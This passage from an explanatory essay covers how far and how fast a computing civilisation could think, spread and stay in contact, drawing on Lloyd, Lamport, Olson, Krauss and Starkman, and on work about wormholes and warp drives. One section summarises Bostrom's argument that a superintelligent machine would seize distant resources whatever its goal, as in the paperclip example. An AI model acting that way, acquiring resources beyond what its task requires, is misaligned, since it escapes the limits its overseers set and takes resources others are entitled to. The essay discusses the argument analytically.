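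Serial work, in which each step needs the result of the one before, runs better on a more compact machine. Squeezing the same kilogram into a smaller space brings the parts closer together without changing the total number of operations per second. Only in a black hole can every bit affect every other within about one flip, and compressing the machine that far reduces its memory from 2 × 10^31 bits to 4 × 10^16. Lloyd concludes that tasks that need a lot of memory or divide easily into parts run better on a larger machine with its energy spread out evenly.

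A machine a light-year across would be extremely parallel. If each bit flips 10^15 times per second, Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter, it can flip 3 × 10^22 times while one signal crosses the machine. The machine would also have to be more accurate than a smaller one. Lloyd shows that the highest error rate a computer can tolerate is roughly one divided by the number of times a bit can flip during a crossing, because information about errors has to reach the surface before it can leave the machine.

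How much faster can a larger machine finish a task? Suppose that it must deliver an answer at one place after a time $T$. An operation performed $s$ seconds before the deadline can affect the answer only if it happens within a distance $cs$ of that place. The useful part of the machine is therefore a sphere that shrinks to a point as the deadline approaches, which is the answer's past light cone. If each cubic metre can perform at most $\nu$ operations per second, the number that can contribute to the answer is

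$$N = \int_0^T \tfrac{4}{3}\pi (cs)^3\,\nu\,ds = \tfrac{\pi}{3}\,\nu c^3 T^4.$$

Turning this round gives the shortest time in which a task of $N$ operations can finish:

$$T = \left(\frac{3N}{\pi \nu c^3}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Doubling the time allows up to sixteen times as many operations, whereas a machine of fixed size would get only twice as many. If the question also starts where the answer is due, a part of the machine is useful only if the question can reach it and its reply can get back in time. That cuts the number of operations to an eighth, but the number still grows as the fourth power of the time.

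Fisher (1988), in *Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think*, proved a general form of this bound that also accounts for the data. Inputs take up space that signals have to cross, so a task with $I$ inputs needs a time that grows at least as the cube root of $I$. Fisher's example is the standard method of multiplying two $n \times n$ tables of numbers, which takes about $n^3$ operations and so a time of order $n^{3/4}$ in three dimensions. If signals took no time, it could finish in about $\log n$ steps. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, reviews many physical limits on computers and finds most too loose to matter in practice, but judges this one reasonably tight.

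The bound matters most for tasks whose work grows exponentially, such as searching for a secret key. Trying all $2^n$ keys of $n$ bits takes a time of order $2^{n/4}$ at best, which is still exponential. A computer of fixed size needs twice as long for each extra bit, and an ideal machine of unlimited size would need twice as long for every four extra bits. With a thousand times longer to run, the ideal machine could search keys only 40 bits longer. Even that is an overestimate, because gravity allows the mass of a very large machine to grow only in proportion to its radius. The operations then increase as $T^2$ instead of $T^4$, and the gain is 20 bits.

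The fourth root also assumes that the task divides perfectly. If a program scrambles a number a billion times, and each round starts from the previous result, a second computer doesn't help. Markov notes that there are many less obvious cases, where programmers have found a fast solution but no good way to split up the work. The conjecture that some of these problems can never be split efficiently is called P ≠ NC.

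### Agreeing on what happened first

A single mind also needs one account of what has happened to it, and a machine with long internal delays doesn't automatically have one. In his 1978 paper *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed how to construct one. He later wrote that the idea of timestamping messages came from a note by Paul Johnson and Bob Thomas, and that understanding special relativity let him see at once what they were trying to do. In relativity, observers can disagree about which of two distant events came first unless one could have influenced the other. Likewise, one event in a computer network definitely precedes another only if the same computer did both in that order, or if one or more messages could have carried news of the first to the second.

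Lamport's method uses an agreed rule to order the remaining events. Each computer keeps a counter, raises it at every event and attaches the number to every message it sends. When a message arrives with a higher number, the receiver raises its own counter above that number, so a cause always has a lower number than its effects. If two events have the same number, an agreed ranking of the computers decides which counts as earlier. Computers that start identical and carry out the same commands in this order will stay identical, so the network behaves like one computer.

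Before a computer carries out command number 50, it must receive a later message from every other computer to confirm that no earlier command is still on its way. In a network 100 light-years across, that takes at least a century. The network could still get through a very long list of commands, because thousands can be in transit at once, but each would take effect a hundred years after it was issued.

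Some decisions can't wait for signals to travel between stars. Suppose two parts of the machine, 10 light-years apart, share enough fuel for one large project, and each plans a project on the same day. If both begin immediately, they will need more fuel than they have. If each checks with the other first, neither can start for ten years. They could divide the fuel in advance, but then neither could take account of what the other had just discovered.

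Other tasks tolerate delay well. Parts that search separate lists of possibilities need to report only when they find something. Totals are the same whatever order the contributions arrive in. A simulation of weather or colliding galaxies also divides well across a large computer, because each region depends directly only on its neighbours, which the computer can store nearby. Delay does the most harm when distant parts must keep changing one shared plan.

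### Living with the delay

The simplest reply is that a large mind could think slowly. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* describes a hierarchy in which small groups of processors work quickly and exchange results more slowly. The civilisation as a whole could then experience the universe as moving at a convenient speed, even if each member saw it as frozen.

Nothing in physics forbids a machine light-years across from thinking as one, but it would think very slowly. Sandberg's limit of 30,000 kilometres for a human-like mind allows a tenth of a second for a signal to cross it. If the same mind were one light-year across, a tenth of a second of its thought would take a year, and it would have had only 44 years of thought since the Big Bang. A mind as wide as the Milky Way would have had less than four hours. It would have about three more years of thought before stars stop forming,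 100 trillion years from now. Its parts could do an enormous amount of work in parallel while a signal crossed it, but it would have few chances to change direction as a whole.

Slower thinking also saves energy, but using the saving to build a larger machine may make it less unified. In one design in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, overheating limits a computer running at full speed to a radius of 470 metres. Running it at about 3 per cent of that speed cuts the heat from each cubic metre a thousandfold and allows a radius of 470 kilometres. The largest region whose parts can stay in step becomes only about 32 times wider, so the larger machine contains some 32,000 times as many separate regions.

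A civilisation could instead divide its work so that the parts seldom need one another. How well this works depends on how much each part can do between messages. Ten rounds of exchange across the Milky Way take a million years. If each part has ten million years of work to do before every round, the exchanges add only 1 per cent to the total. If each has only one year of work, the machine spends nearly all its time waiting. Parts working separately also act on outdated information, repeat one another's discoveries and may have changed their methods by the time they compare results.

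Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, propose that everyone in a civilisation live on ships moving fast enough to slow time on board. A clock on a ship moving at speed $v$ runs slow by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}$ compared with clocks at rest among the stars. The ships accelerate at about the strength of Earth's gravity until this factor reaches 10^4, then slow down and meet other ships at agreed places. Each leg covers about 20,000 light-years and takes 20 years on board. A traveller could cross the Milky Way in a century of ship time, and people who parted at one meeting could meet again having aged equally.

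Reiss and Feng estimate that a ship with the mass of a kilometre-wide asteroid would need about 10^22 watts, a billion times what humanity uses now. The Sun's whole output could drive tens of thousands of such ships. Hitting a stationary 100-kilogram object at top speed would release about as much energy as the Chicxulub asteroid impact 66 million years ago. At that speed, a ship turning as sharply as its passengers could bear would follow a circle 95 million light-years in radius. Enemies could also appear with little warning, because the 10,000 years between hunter-gatherers and space probes would pass in one year on board. Reiss and Feng leave open whether anything larger than a subatomic particle could reach such speeds.

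They also consider a less demanding version in orbit around the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. There, human bodies could safely tolerate time slowing by a factor of about 100, and about a million stars lie within 100 light-years. A ship might still need up to 4.5 × 10^19 watts to overcome drag from the surrounding gas.

This solution helps people with bodies and limited lifespans much more than it helps machines. Time slows by a factor of 10^4 only at top speed, and the average over a whole leg is about a thousandfold. A computer could shorten its subjective delays by the same amount without ships, by lowering its clock speed a thousandfold. Unlike a lower clock speed, slowed time also slows the aging of hardware. But even after a thousandfold slowing, a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human would still wait 200 million years of its own time for a reply from across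 the galaxy.

### What "one mind" would have to mean

On a strict definition, a machine is one mind if every part can draw on the current state of every other part within a single moment of thought. The speed of its thought therefore limits its size. It could be a few centimetres across at the pace of modern chips, or one light-year across if each moment lasted a year.

Sandberg suggests that this definition is too strict, since the human mind would not meet it either. Fast, low-level systems in the brain handle most perception and movement on their own. Consciousness lags several hundred milliseconds behind, yet is experienced as the source of what those systems did. People still experience themselves as one person after losing the main bundle of nerves joining the two halves of the brain. Sandberg conjectures that a mind with more layers than ours could be much larger and remain unified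 at the highest level, because the lower layers would do most of the work.

The comparison shows that the top layer of a mind can be slow, but it holds only if the lower layers change little while the top layer catches up. The parts of a brain change very little in half a second. In a machine 10 light-years across whose parts are minds running a million times faster than ours, each part lives through ten million years of its own time before it learns of a decision made on the far side. By then it may have different aims, or no longer understand the decision. Such a machine would be more like a civilisation with a long shared history than a person with slow nerves. Simple, unchanging parts would carry out the decision when it arrived, but the machine would then lack the fast thinking that made it impressive.

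A more useful test of whether a machine can think as one is whether its parts change little in the time a signal takes to cross it. If so, reports from the parts are still true when they arrive, and the decisions of the whole still make sense when they reach the parts. A machine light-years across could pass this test if its parts stayed stable for decades. It could then think as one about matters that take centuries, while its parts made faster decisions on their own.

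### Turning inward

Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) argues that minds that wanted to be both fast and coherent would keep their technology compact. Subjective delay adds an economic reason to stay small. For a mind running a million times faster than ours, a probe's ten-year trip to a star would feel like ten million years, so building a better computer at home may look like a much quicker return on the same effort.

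The futurist John Smart has turned this preference into a general law. His 2012 paper, *The transcension hypothesis*, proposes that a universal process of development guides every sufficiently advanced civilisation into "inner space". Messerly (2016), in *The "Transcension Hypothesis" and the "Fermi Paradox"*, describes this as ever smaller, denser and more efficient uses of matter and energy, ending in something like a black hole. The survey *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) treats Smart's idea as a variation on the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's much older idea that advanced civilisations turn into something we would not recognise as civilisations. If Smart is right, no civilisation would want to fill the universe, so intelligence would never spread that far.

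Lloyd's calculation gives the idea some physical support, since the black hole is the only computer in it that works entirely in series. But although a compressed computer is faster on serial tasks, it has far less memory and performs no more operations in total, so a civilisation that wanted to run as many minds as possible would have little reason to compress itself. Density also has limits, and Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread outwards once it nears them.

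The most common objection is that if a million civilisations turned inward and one sent out self-copying probes, those probes could still spread through every galaxy within reach. A single dissenting member of a civilisation could do the same if it had the means to launch them. In his paper, as quoted in Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020), Smart replies that civilisations which resist turning inward would be "developmental failures" and therefore very rare, just as development seldom goes wrong late in an organism's life. He allows for some brief broadcasts or minor engineering in small parts of a few galaxies.

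Smart's argument is weak if it relies only on expanding civilisations being rare, because a civilisation that expands leaves more descendants with every star it settles. An embryo that develops wrongly usually dies and leaves none. Smart would have to show that expanders almost never arise, or that they always stop soon after they start, and the comparison with embryos gives no reason to expect either.

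Ivliev argues that a civilisation could keep most of its activity in efficient local computers and still send cheap probes, archives and seed systems to nearby stars. A mind no larger than a room could own machines throughout the galaxy, as long as its thinking did not depend on them.

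## How much of a spreading civilisation would lose contact for ever

Within a galaxy, or a group of galaxies that gravity holds together, a machine that sends a message always gets a reply if it waits long enough. Over larger distances, the expansion of space can prevent a reply from ever arriving. In 2022 the physicist S. Jay Olson calculated how much of a spreading civilisation would lose contact for ever. The share depends almost entirely on how fast the civilisation expands, and at high speeds it is most of the territory.

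### The distance budget

Light that leaves now can cover at most 16.5 billion light-years of comoving distance, the radius of the affectable universe. Olson treats this distance, $R_{\max}$, as a limit on travel and signals combined. A frontier moving at a fraction $v$ of light speed covers $v$ times the comoving distance that light covers in the same time. By the time settlers reach a galaxy at distance $R$, light could have covered $R/v$, which leaves $R_{\max} - R/v$ for signals. Each one-way signal between the colony and home then uses up another $R$.

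Suppose that the colony reports home as soon as the settlers arrive, home replies at once, the colony answers the reply, and so on. Olson calls the number of these one-way signals, $n$, the degree of conversation. The furthest colony that can manage $n$ signals lies at the distance $R_n$ that uses up the whole budget:

$$\frac{R_n}{v} + nR_n = R_{\max}, \quad\text{so}\quad R_n = \frac{vR_{\max}}{1+vn}.$$

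Setting $n = 0$ gives $R_0 = vR_{\max}$, the furthest point the frontier ever reaches. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, the share of the final volume that lies within $R_n$ is

$$\left(\frac{R_n}{R_0}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{(1+vn)^3}.$$

A civilisation spreading at half the speed of light eventually reaches 8.3 billion light-years from home. Only colonies within 5.5 billion light-years, which occupy 30 per cent of the volume it reaches, can ever report home. To get a reply as well, a colony must be within 4.1 billion light-years, a region that makes up 12.5 per cent of the volume.

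Half of the volume is out of contact when $(1+v)^3 = 2$, which gives Olson's threshold of 26 per cent of light speed. As the speed approaches that of light, the share out of contact rises towards seven-eighths. The table applies his formula to Ord's count of 20 billion reachable galaxies.

| Expansion speed | Furthest colony (billion light-years) | Galaxies settled | Furthest colony that can report home (billion light-years) | Galaxies that can report home | Share that can report home |
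|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 1.7 | 20 million | 1.5 | 15 million | 75% |
| 26% | 4.3 | 350 million | 3.4 | 180 million | 50% |
| 50% | 8.3 | 2.5 billion | 5.5 | 740 million | 30% |
| 80% | 13.2 | 10.2 billion | 7.3 | 1.8 billion | 17% |
| 99% | 16.3 | 19.4 billion | 8.2 | 2.5 billion | 13% |

A civilisation that expands faster reaches more galaxies but loses contact with a larger share of them. Expanding faster never reduces the number that stay in contact. Going from 50 to 99 per cent of light speed more than triples the number of galaxies from which signals can reach home, while the number from which they can't rises almost tenfold.

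Nearby colonies can exchange messages for much longer, though not for ever. If each message has to wait for the one before, Olson gives limits of about 2,770, 1,510 and 70 messages over the whole future of the universe for three nearby groups of galaxies. By his formula, these correspond to distances of roughly 6 million, 11 million and 230 million light-years.

The calculation assumes standard cosmology, no rivals, and a frontier that sets out now and keeps a constant speed. The constant speed is reasonable if probes stop and relaunch at each galaxy. In a 2017 paper, Olson tested this on 44,215 galaxies from a computer simulation of the universe, with no hop longer than 60 million light-years. The routes were on average only about 1 per cent longer than a straight line. Probes that coast the whole way cover much less distance. Armstrong and Sandberg's design that launches at half the speed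 of light reaches 4 billion light-years, less than half the distance in the table.

If rivals took the distant territory first, a civilisation might not spread far enough to lose contact with any of its colonies. Hanson and colleagues estimated that an expanding civilisation would hold at most 30 million galaxies by the time it met others. A sphere containing that many has a radius of about 1.9 billion light-years. If the frontier moved at half of light speed or faster, even the outermost colony could exchange at least six signals with home.

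### What contact amounts to

Being able to report home is a weak form of contact, because reports from the most distant colonies would take billions of years to arrive. If the frontier moved at half the speed of light, settlers would reach a galaxy 5 billion light-years away about 16 billion years from now, and their first report would get home about 25 billion years after that. A report from a colony exactly at the 5.5-billion-light-year limit would never arrive.

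Heyl (2013), in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, finds similarly long waits for a crewed rocket that accelerates at one Earth gravity and turns back near Ord's halfway limit. If the crew covered 90 per cent of the maximum round-trip distance, 36 billion years would pass on Earth before they returned. If they covered 99 per cent, 72 billion years would pass. The crew would age only about a century on either trip.

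A colony too far away to report home can still receive old messages from home. If a frontier moved at almost light speed, a colony 12 billion light-years away could eventually receive messages home sent during roughly the next five billion years, but none sent later. Home could therefore keep sending instructions without ever learning what the colony did with them.

Olson's formula also shows how far colonies can stay in touch with one another. If settlers reach two colonies at the same moment, at equal distances on opposite sides of home, a message between them has to travel twice as far as a message home, so it counts as two signals in the budget. Colonies can therefore all send messages to one another on arrival only if they are within $R_2$ of home. At half of light speed, this region is one-eighth of the final volume. Near light speed, it is one twenty-seventh, or about 740 million galaxies.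 Colonies farther out can still communicate with their neighbours, but the civilisation as a whole is divided into overlapping regions of contact, and not every colony can communicate with every other.

### How much energy could come home

A civilisation that wants one powerful machine might use distant galaxies as fuel instead of settling them. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman (2004) calculate how much energy it could collect. They imagine a shell of self-replicating devices moving outwards at about the speed of light. Each device builds machines that convert nearby matter into radiation and beam the energy home. The machines might convert the matter by making tiny black holes that evaporate almost instantly.

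To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that the universe has already settled into steady doubling, which puts the event horizon at $c/H$, where $H$ is the expansion rate. With their value for $H$, this is about 14 billion light-years. Let $x$ be the distance of some matter as a fraction of the horizon distance. Expansion stretches the radiation on its way home, so the fraction of its energy that arrives is

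$$\frac{1-2x}{1-x}.$$

Of the energy sent back from a quarter of the way to the horizon, two-thirds arrives. The fraction falls to 18 per cent from 45 per cent of the way, and to zero from halfway or beyond. A sphere reaching halfway to the horizon encloses one-eighth of the volume within it. Olson's formula gives the same fraction for $v = 1$ and $n = 1$, because in both cases something travels out at light speed and a signal has to come back. The two calculations place the horizon at slightly different distances, but the fraction does not depend on that distance.

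Krauss and Starkman multiply this eighth by another eighth to account for the stretching of the radiation, and conclude that a civilisation could collect 1/64 of the energy now in matter within the horizon. The total might be about twice as large because dark energy doesn't yet dominate completely. They put the energy at 3.5 × 10^67 joules, comparable to the energy released by converting all the ordinary matter within today's horizon.

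Their second factor of one eighth seems too severe. The calculation lowers the density of matter as space expands, but it also uses comoving volume, in which that density stays constant, so it counts the thinning twice. Counting it once gives a share of about 1/22. They also leave out a loss. Sandberg and colleagues point out that because momentum is conserved, a machine that turns matter entirely into radiation can send only half of that radiation inwards. With both corrections, the share is about 1/44, so the published figure is too low by less than a factor of two.

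### From energy to bits

Krauss and Starkman then divide the energy by the amount needed to process one bit, which they take to be $kT\ln 2$ at the temperature of the horizon's radiation. At about 2.8 × 10^−30 kelvin, this gives a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the entire future. Gurses puts the number of irreversible operations possible within the horizon about 370 times higher, mostly because Krauss and Starkman count only matter, and only the part of its energy that reaches home.

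The formula gives the energy needed to erase a bit, so it doesn't limit a reversible computer's other operations. According to *The Beginning and the End*, Krauss and Starkman argued in 2000 that consciousness or any other sophisticated processing must erase information. That is a good reason to expect the total number of operations to be finite, but a machine that erases few bits might still perform far more than they calculated.

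The limit also assumes the most favourable temperature possible. At 10^−8 kelvin, which Sandberg and colleagues consider more realistic, the same energy would be enough to erase only about 4 × 10^98 bits. If Bennett and colleagues are right that a colder sky helps only once everything else is used up, the limit leaves out whatever the civilisation computed before then.

Could distant machines do better by computing on the spot and sending only their answers? They would avoid the loss of energy on the way home, but they would have a deadline. For a machine that starts work when a light-speed frontier arrives, Krauss and Starkman give the time before it must send its answer as

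$$t = \frac{1}{H}\ln\left(\frac{1-x}{x}\right).$$

A machine a quarter of the way to the horizon has about 15 billion years before its answers can no longer reach home. At 45 per cent of the way it has less than 3 billion, and at half it has none. In one estimate, a network of such machines would process about a sixth as many bits as one computer at home, even if each machine performed the most operations that quantum mechanics allows before its deadline. The formulas as printed give closer to a ninth. The comparison is rough, since it counts operations in the network but erasures at home. Still, it gives a reason to keep a large computer in one place, because energy stored at home can be saved until computing takes the least energy, while a distant machine has to finish in time for its answers to arrive.

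### Six hundred years of Moore's law

Krauss and Starkman use their total to calculate how long Moore's law could continue. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, and with it computing power, doubles every 18 months to two years. They say no civilisation could keep this up for more than 600 years. Their total of 1.35 × 10^120 is about $2^{399}$, so a count that starts at one bit reaches it after roughly 400 doublings, which take 600 years at 18 months each.

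Starting from one bit overstates the time left. Starting instead from Lloyd's figure of 10^21 bits for all the world's computers in 2001 leaves about 330 doublings, which would take 495 years. Errors in the energy estimate matter much less, because doubling the energy would postpone the end by only 18 months.

Moore's law could last at most 600 years, and growth would have to slow long before then, because the energy counted in the total computation would take tens of billions of years to arrive. In 600 years, a civilisation expanding at light speed could bring energy home from at most 300 light-years away, since the trip out and the trip back each take 300 years. The light cage limit is tighter still, at 6.5 light-years from home for a civilisation that doubles its matter every 18 months. The cosmic horizon limits how much anyone can compute in total, but these closer limits would end Moore's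 law first.

### Moving the matter instead

A civilisation can stay in contact with matter it brings into its home group for as long as the group holds together, which is longer than it could with any distant colony. *Life Versus Dark Energy* (Hooper, 2018) proposes bringing whole stars home by surrounding each one with collectors and using the star's own light to drive it towards the centre.

Hooper limits the suitable stars to those of 0.2 to 1 times the Sun's mass, because heavier ones would burn out on the way and very light ones give too little power to escape the expansion. If all the energy of its light became kinetic energy, a star like the Sun could reach 1.2 per cent of light speed in a billion years. Mirrors alone would give it less than a hundredth of that speed, so the civilisation would also have to expel some of the star's mass as propellant. Hooper leaves open how it would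 do this.

With a top speed of a tenth of light speed, the civilisation could gather stars from up to about 210 million light-years away. Hooper estimates that 30 billion years from now, this would make the starlight available in the Local Group several thousand times greater than it would otherwise be. The stars would still come from only about two-millionths of the affectable universe.

Sandberg and colleagues find that a civilisation that colonised at light speed could then use the best rockets physics allows to bring home at most 7.7 per cent of the mass within its reach, about 2,700 times the mass of a typical supercluster. They ignore the energy needed to stop and the extra speed required by the universe's accelerating expansion, so the real share would be smaller. If gas and dark matter can't power the move, the amount falls about a hundredfold.

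### What is a silent colony worth?

Whether losing contact should stop a civilisation from expanding depends on what it wants. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that a superintelligent machine would have reasons to gather resources whatever its final goal. Even if it cared only about what happened on its home planet, it could use distant matter to build stronger defences, or computers to work out better ways to run the planet. Once self-replicating probes exist, expansion needs only one successful launch, so even small benefits would justify it.

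A machine with a very modest goal could still expand this way. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check and recheck its count. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the machine would continue because it had no better use for the resources. He expects it to stop expanding only when the accelerating expansion of the universe puts further matter out of reach.

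In Olson's geometry, a machine with purely local goals would have reason to stop expanding sooner. A colony beyond $R_1$ can send home no energy, matter or information, so it is worth nothing to such a machine. It cannot help defend home either, because if its signals can never reach home, neither can a rival that passes the colony after the settlers arrive. A machine with local goals that could expand at almost light speed would therefore have no reason to take seven-eighths of the volume it could otherwise fill.

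If the civilisation preferred earlier benefits to later ones, it would stop even sooner. Bostrom answers that discounting the future wouldn't end the expansion, because the resources used for a later probe are discounted by the same factor as its benefit. This works while the delay between using the resources and getting the benefit stays about the same. Near $R_1$ that delay grows without limit, so the discounted benefit falls towards zero while the value of the resources does not.

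A civilisation that values its colonies for their own sake has no reason to stop at $R_1$. If its goal is for as many people as possible to live good lives, lives in galaxies permanently out of contact count as much as any others. Sandberg and colleagues draw a similar distinction, but they expect a civilisation that values lasting connection to gain little from anything beyond the largest cluster it can hold together. They add that some civilisations might even prefer to lose contact, since the expanding space between colonies would protect each one from invasion.

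If a civilisation expanded at almost light speed and valued every colony equally, most of what it achieved would lie beyond $R_1$. It could never learn whether those colonies had succeeded, so whether to launch the probes would depend on how far it trusted the colonies' goals to survive without correction.

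## Whether the speed of light can be got round

The limits on reach and contact worked out so far are based on the assumption that nothing travels faster than light, but Kurzweil's 300-year forecast depends on something doing so. The usual candidates are quantum entanglement, wormholes and warp drives.

### Why entanglement carries no message

Two particles are entangled when quantum mechanics gives them a joint state but gives neither a definite state of its own. Suppose that a machine on Earth and a machine in a distant galaxy each hold one particle of such a pair, and that each measures its particle's spin along a direction of its choice. In a common kind of pair, if the Earth's result is "up", the distant result is "up" with probability $\sin^2(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. If the Earth's result is "down", the probability is $\cos^2(\theta/2)$. The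 machine on Earth can change $\theta$ at will, which looks like a way to send a message. But it can't choose its own result, which is "up" half the time. The distant machine therefore gets "up" with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sin^2(\theta/2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos^2(\theta/2) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

whatever the angle. The distant results look like coin tosses, and the pattern appears only when someone compares the two records, which can travel no faster than light. Kurzweil himself grants that entanglement sends only randomness.

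Quantum teleportation has the same limit. Gao, Jafferis and Wall explain in *Traversable Wormholes via a Double Trace Deformation* (2016) that a sender who shares an entangled pair with a receiver can transfer the state of a third particle. The sender makes a measurement with four possible results and sends the result by ordinary means. Until it arrives, the receiver doesn't know which of four operations will recover the state.

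### Tunnels through space

Getting round the speed of light seems more feasible in general relativity, because the limit applies only locally. Alcubierre (1994), in *The warp drive*, points out that nothing can overtake light travelling right beside it, but curved space can still let a traveller arrive before light that took another route.

If a wormhole is much shorter than the route outside, someone could walk through it and beat a beam of light that went the long way. According to Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron (2026), in *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes*, modern interest began when Michael Morris and Kip Thorne worked out what a wormhole would need for travellers to cross it. The hardest requirement is matter that violates the null energy condition. For a fluid with energy density $\rho$ and pressure $P$, this condition is

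$$\rho + P \ge 0,$$

and all familiar matter obeys it. A wormhole has to violate it because light rays converge as they enter one mouth and must spread out again as they leave the other. Ordinary matter only pulls rays together. Spreading them takes negative energy.

Quantum fields can have negative energy, but only within limits. *Wormhole Restrictions from Quantum Energy Inequalities* (Kontou, 2024) reviews these limits. The longer the negative energy lasts, the less of it there can be. Under the first such limit, a flow of negative energy that lasts ten times as long can be only a hundredth as strong.

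The most important rule for wormholes concerns the energy a light ray meets along its whole path. If the ray is the fastest route between every pair of points on it, physicists expect that energy to average zero or more. A ray through a shortcut is the fastest route by definition, so the rule applies to it. The rays therefore can't spread out, and nobody can get through. Kontou reports no counterexample to the rule when quantum fields and gravity are treated consistently together. Maldacena, Milekhin and Popov note in *Traversable wormholes in four dimensions* (2018) that others have proved it for flat space. For curved space in general, it is unproven but well supported.

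The rule allows "long" wormholes, which take longer to cross than the space outside. A light ray through one doesn't take the fastest route, so the average energy along its path can be negative.

The two best-founded designs both need this exemption. Gao and colleagues begin with a black hole that has two outside regions, in a model universe with a different shape from ours. A wormhole joins the regions, but it normally pinches off before anything can cross. A direct interaction between the two ends creates enough negative energy to hold the wormhole open briefly. If both ends were in the same universe, signals through ordinary space could supply the interaction. Gao and colleagues note that such a wormhole could then be opened only between places that were already in contact and didn't need it.

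Maldacena and colleagues describe a wormhole in four-dimensional space-time that uses ingredients found in standard particle physics, but light would still get from one mouth to the other sooner by going round the outside. The mouths look like two black holes with opposite magnetic charges. Massless charged particles run along the magnetic field lines, through the wormhole and back round outside, and confining them to this loop gives empty space a negative energy. The mouths have to orbit each other so that they don't fall together immediately. They must also be less than about 10^−18 metres apart, about a thousandth of the width of a proton, for known particles to behave as if they had no mass. If someone sends too much energy through, horizons form and the wormhole closes. Maldacena and colleagues leave open whether anyone could make such a wormhole from two separate black holes.

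### Carrying the far end

If the expected rule failed and somebody built a short wormhole, both mouths would start at home, and a ship would have to carry one of them to its destination at less than the speed of light.

A ship carrying one mouth of a wormhole to a star 10 light-years away at 99.5 per cent of light speed would take about ten years by outside clocks but only about one year by its own, because the ship's clocks run slow. If the wormhole's tunnel is very short, clocks at the two mouths agree when compared through it. Someone at home could therefore step into the tunnel one year after the launch, by the clock at home, and come out at the star.

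Over longer distances, wormholes would save an enormous amount of time. A ship that accelerates at one Earth gravity can cover billions of light-years within a century of its own time, so a civilisation with short wormholes could use them to reach galaxies that far away within Kurzweil's 300 years. Colonies beyond the limit for reporting home could send their reports through the wormholes, which would do much to keep the civilisation united.

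Wormholes that a civilisation builds would not extend its reach. Both mouths stay within the future light cone of the place and time where the civilisation made them, so a wormhole made now could never lead outside the affectable universe. Only an existing wormhole with its far mouth already outside that region would change this, and nobody has found one.

### Warp drives

A warp drive needs no tunnel. Alcubierre described a bubble that carries a ship along as space contracts in front and expands behind. In units where light speed is 1, the geometry is

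$$ds^2 = -dt^2 + (dx - vf\,dt)^2 + dy^2 + dz^2,$$

where $v$ is the speed of the bubble and $f$ falls from 1 at the centre to 0 outside. A ship at the centre moves with the bubble, so $dx = v\,dt$ and the bracket is zero. That leaves $ds^2 = -dt^2$, which means that the ship's clock keeps pace with clocks outside, however large $v$ is. The crew feel no acceleration and overtake no light inside the bubble.

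The difficulty is that the bubble's wall, where $f$ changes, needs negative energy even when the bubble moves slowly. In designs like Alcubierre's, the amount grows with the square of the speed. Barzegar and colleagues list further problems that earlier researchers found. The limits on negative energy would make the wall of a faster-than-light bubble almost as thin as the Planck length, and radiation would build up at one edge of the bubble and probably destroy it. Reiss and Feng add that the exotic matter would itself have to move faster than light.

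The worst problem for the spread of intelligence is that a crew can't create or steer a faster-than-light bubble. The front wall lies outside the ship's future light cone, so nothing the crew do can affect it. Somebody else would have to prepare the route first, and those preparations could spread no faster than light. The bubble would then shorten later trips, as a wormhole would, but it would not take anyone to a galaxy that light from home could never reach.

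Several recent proposals claim to remove the need for negative energy, but most of these claims have not held up under closer study. *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives* (2025) finds negative energy in one of the best-known proposals, by Erik Lentz. In *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes*, Le (2026) shows how tests can miss such violations. Energy density depends on who measures it, so it can be positive for one observer and negative for another moving past. In one drive, tests with a single standard observer missed about 73 per cent of the violations sampled in the wall. Le shows that the walls of four leading designs all violate the null energy condition.

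*Constant Velocity Physical Warp Drive Solution* (Fuchs, Helmerich and colleagues, 2024) presents a drive that meets all the energy conditions by adding a heavy shell of ordinary matter. It moves at a constant speed below that of light, so it does not help Kurzweil's argument. Barzegar and colleagues also question whether the matter in the shell is consistent with the geometry. A stronger exception, which Le mentions, is Greg Huey's faster-than-light design, which uses thin membranes and no negative energy. The membranes are not confined to a finite region, so the main theorem against warp drives does not cover them, but the design is far from anything a civilisation could build.

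### Two trips and a return before departure

Any faster-than-light method that works equally well for all travellers leads to the Tolman paradox, in which a reply arrives before the original message was sent. Suppose a bubble carries a message at ten times the speed of light to a star 10 light-years away, arriving just as a ship passes the star, moving away from the Earth at 0.6$c$. If the crew reply using their own bubble, which travels at ten times the speed of light relative to the ship, the reply reaches the Earth 4.3 years before the first bubble left.

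*Causality as a guiding principle for physics beyond General Relativity* (2025) also argues that two warp bubbles can break causal order, though one alone does not. *Warp Drives and Closed Timelike Curves* (2023) constructs a single space-time that joins two warp drives and contains a closed timelike curve. A traveller on such a curve always moves forward in time locally but returns to the starting event.

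A single wormhole is enough to make a time machine. If the ship in the earlier example turns round and brings its wormhole mouth home at the same speed, it arrives 20 years after launch with only two years on its clock. Anyone who enters that mouth comes out of the other one 18 years earlier. Travellers could first return to their own past after only half a light-year of the ship's return trip. Nobody could visit a time before the wormhole existed, so it would not let a civilisation start expanding sooner.

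A law that singled out one frame of reference for all faster-than-light travel could prevent causal loops, but it would violate the principle that physics is the same for all observers in steady motion.

### Making a new wormhole

When Kurzweil raised wormholes in 2005, Tipler replied that a theorem about 40 years old ruled them out. The Tipler and Kurzweil transcript gives the theorem's author as "Bob Garrosh", almost certainly a garbling of Robert Geroch. Geroch published a theorem in 1967 on changes in the topology of space, which is how space is connected, regardless of its size or curvature. A new wormhole changes the topology by adding a handle, like the one on a teacup.

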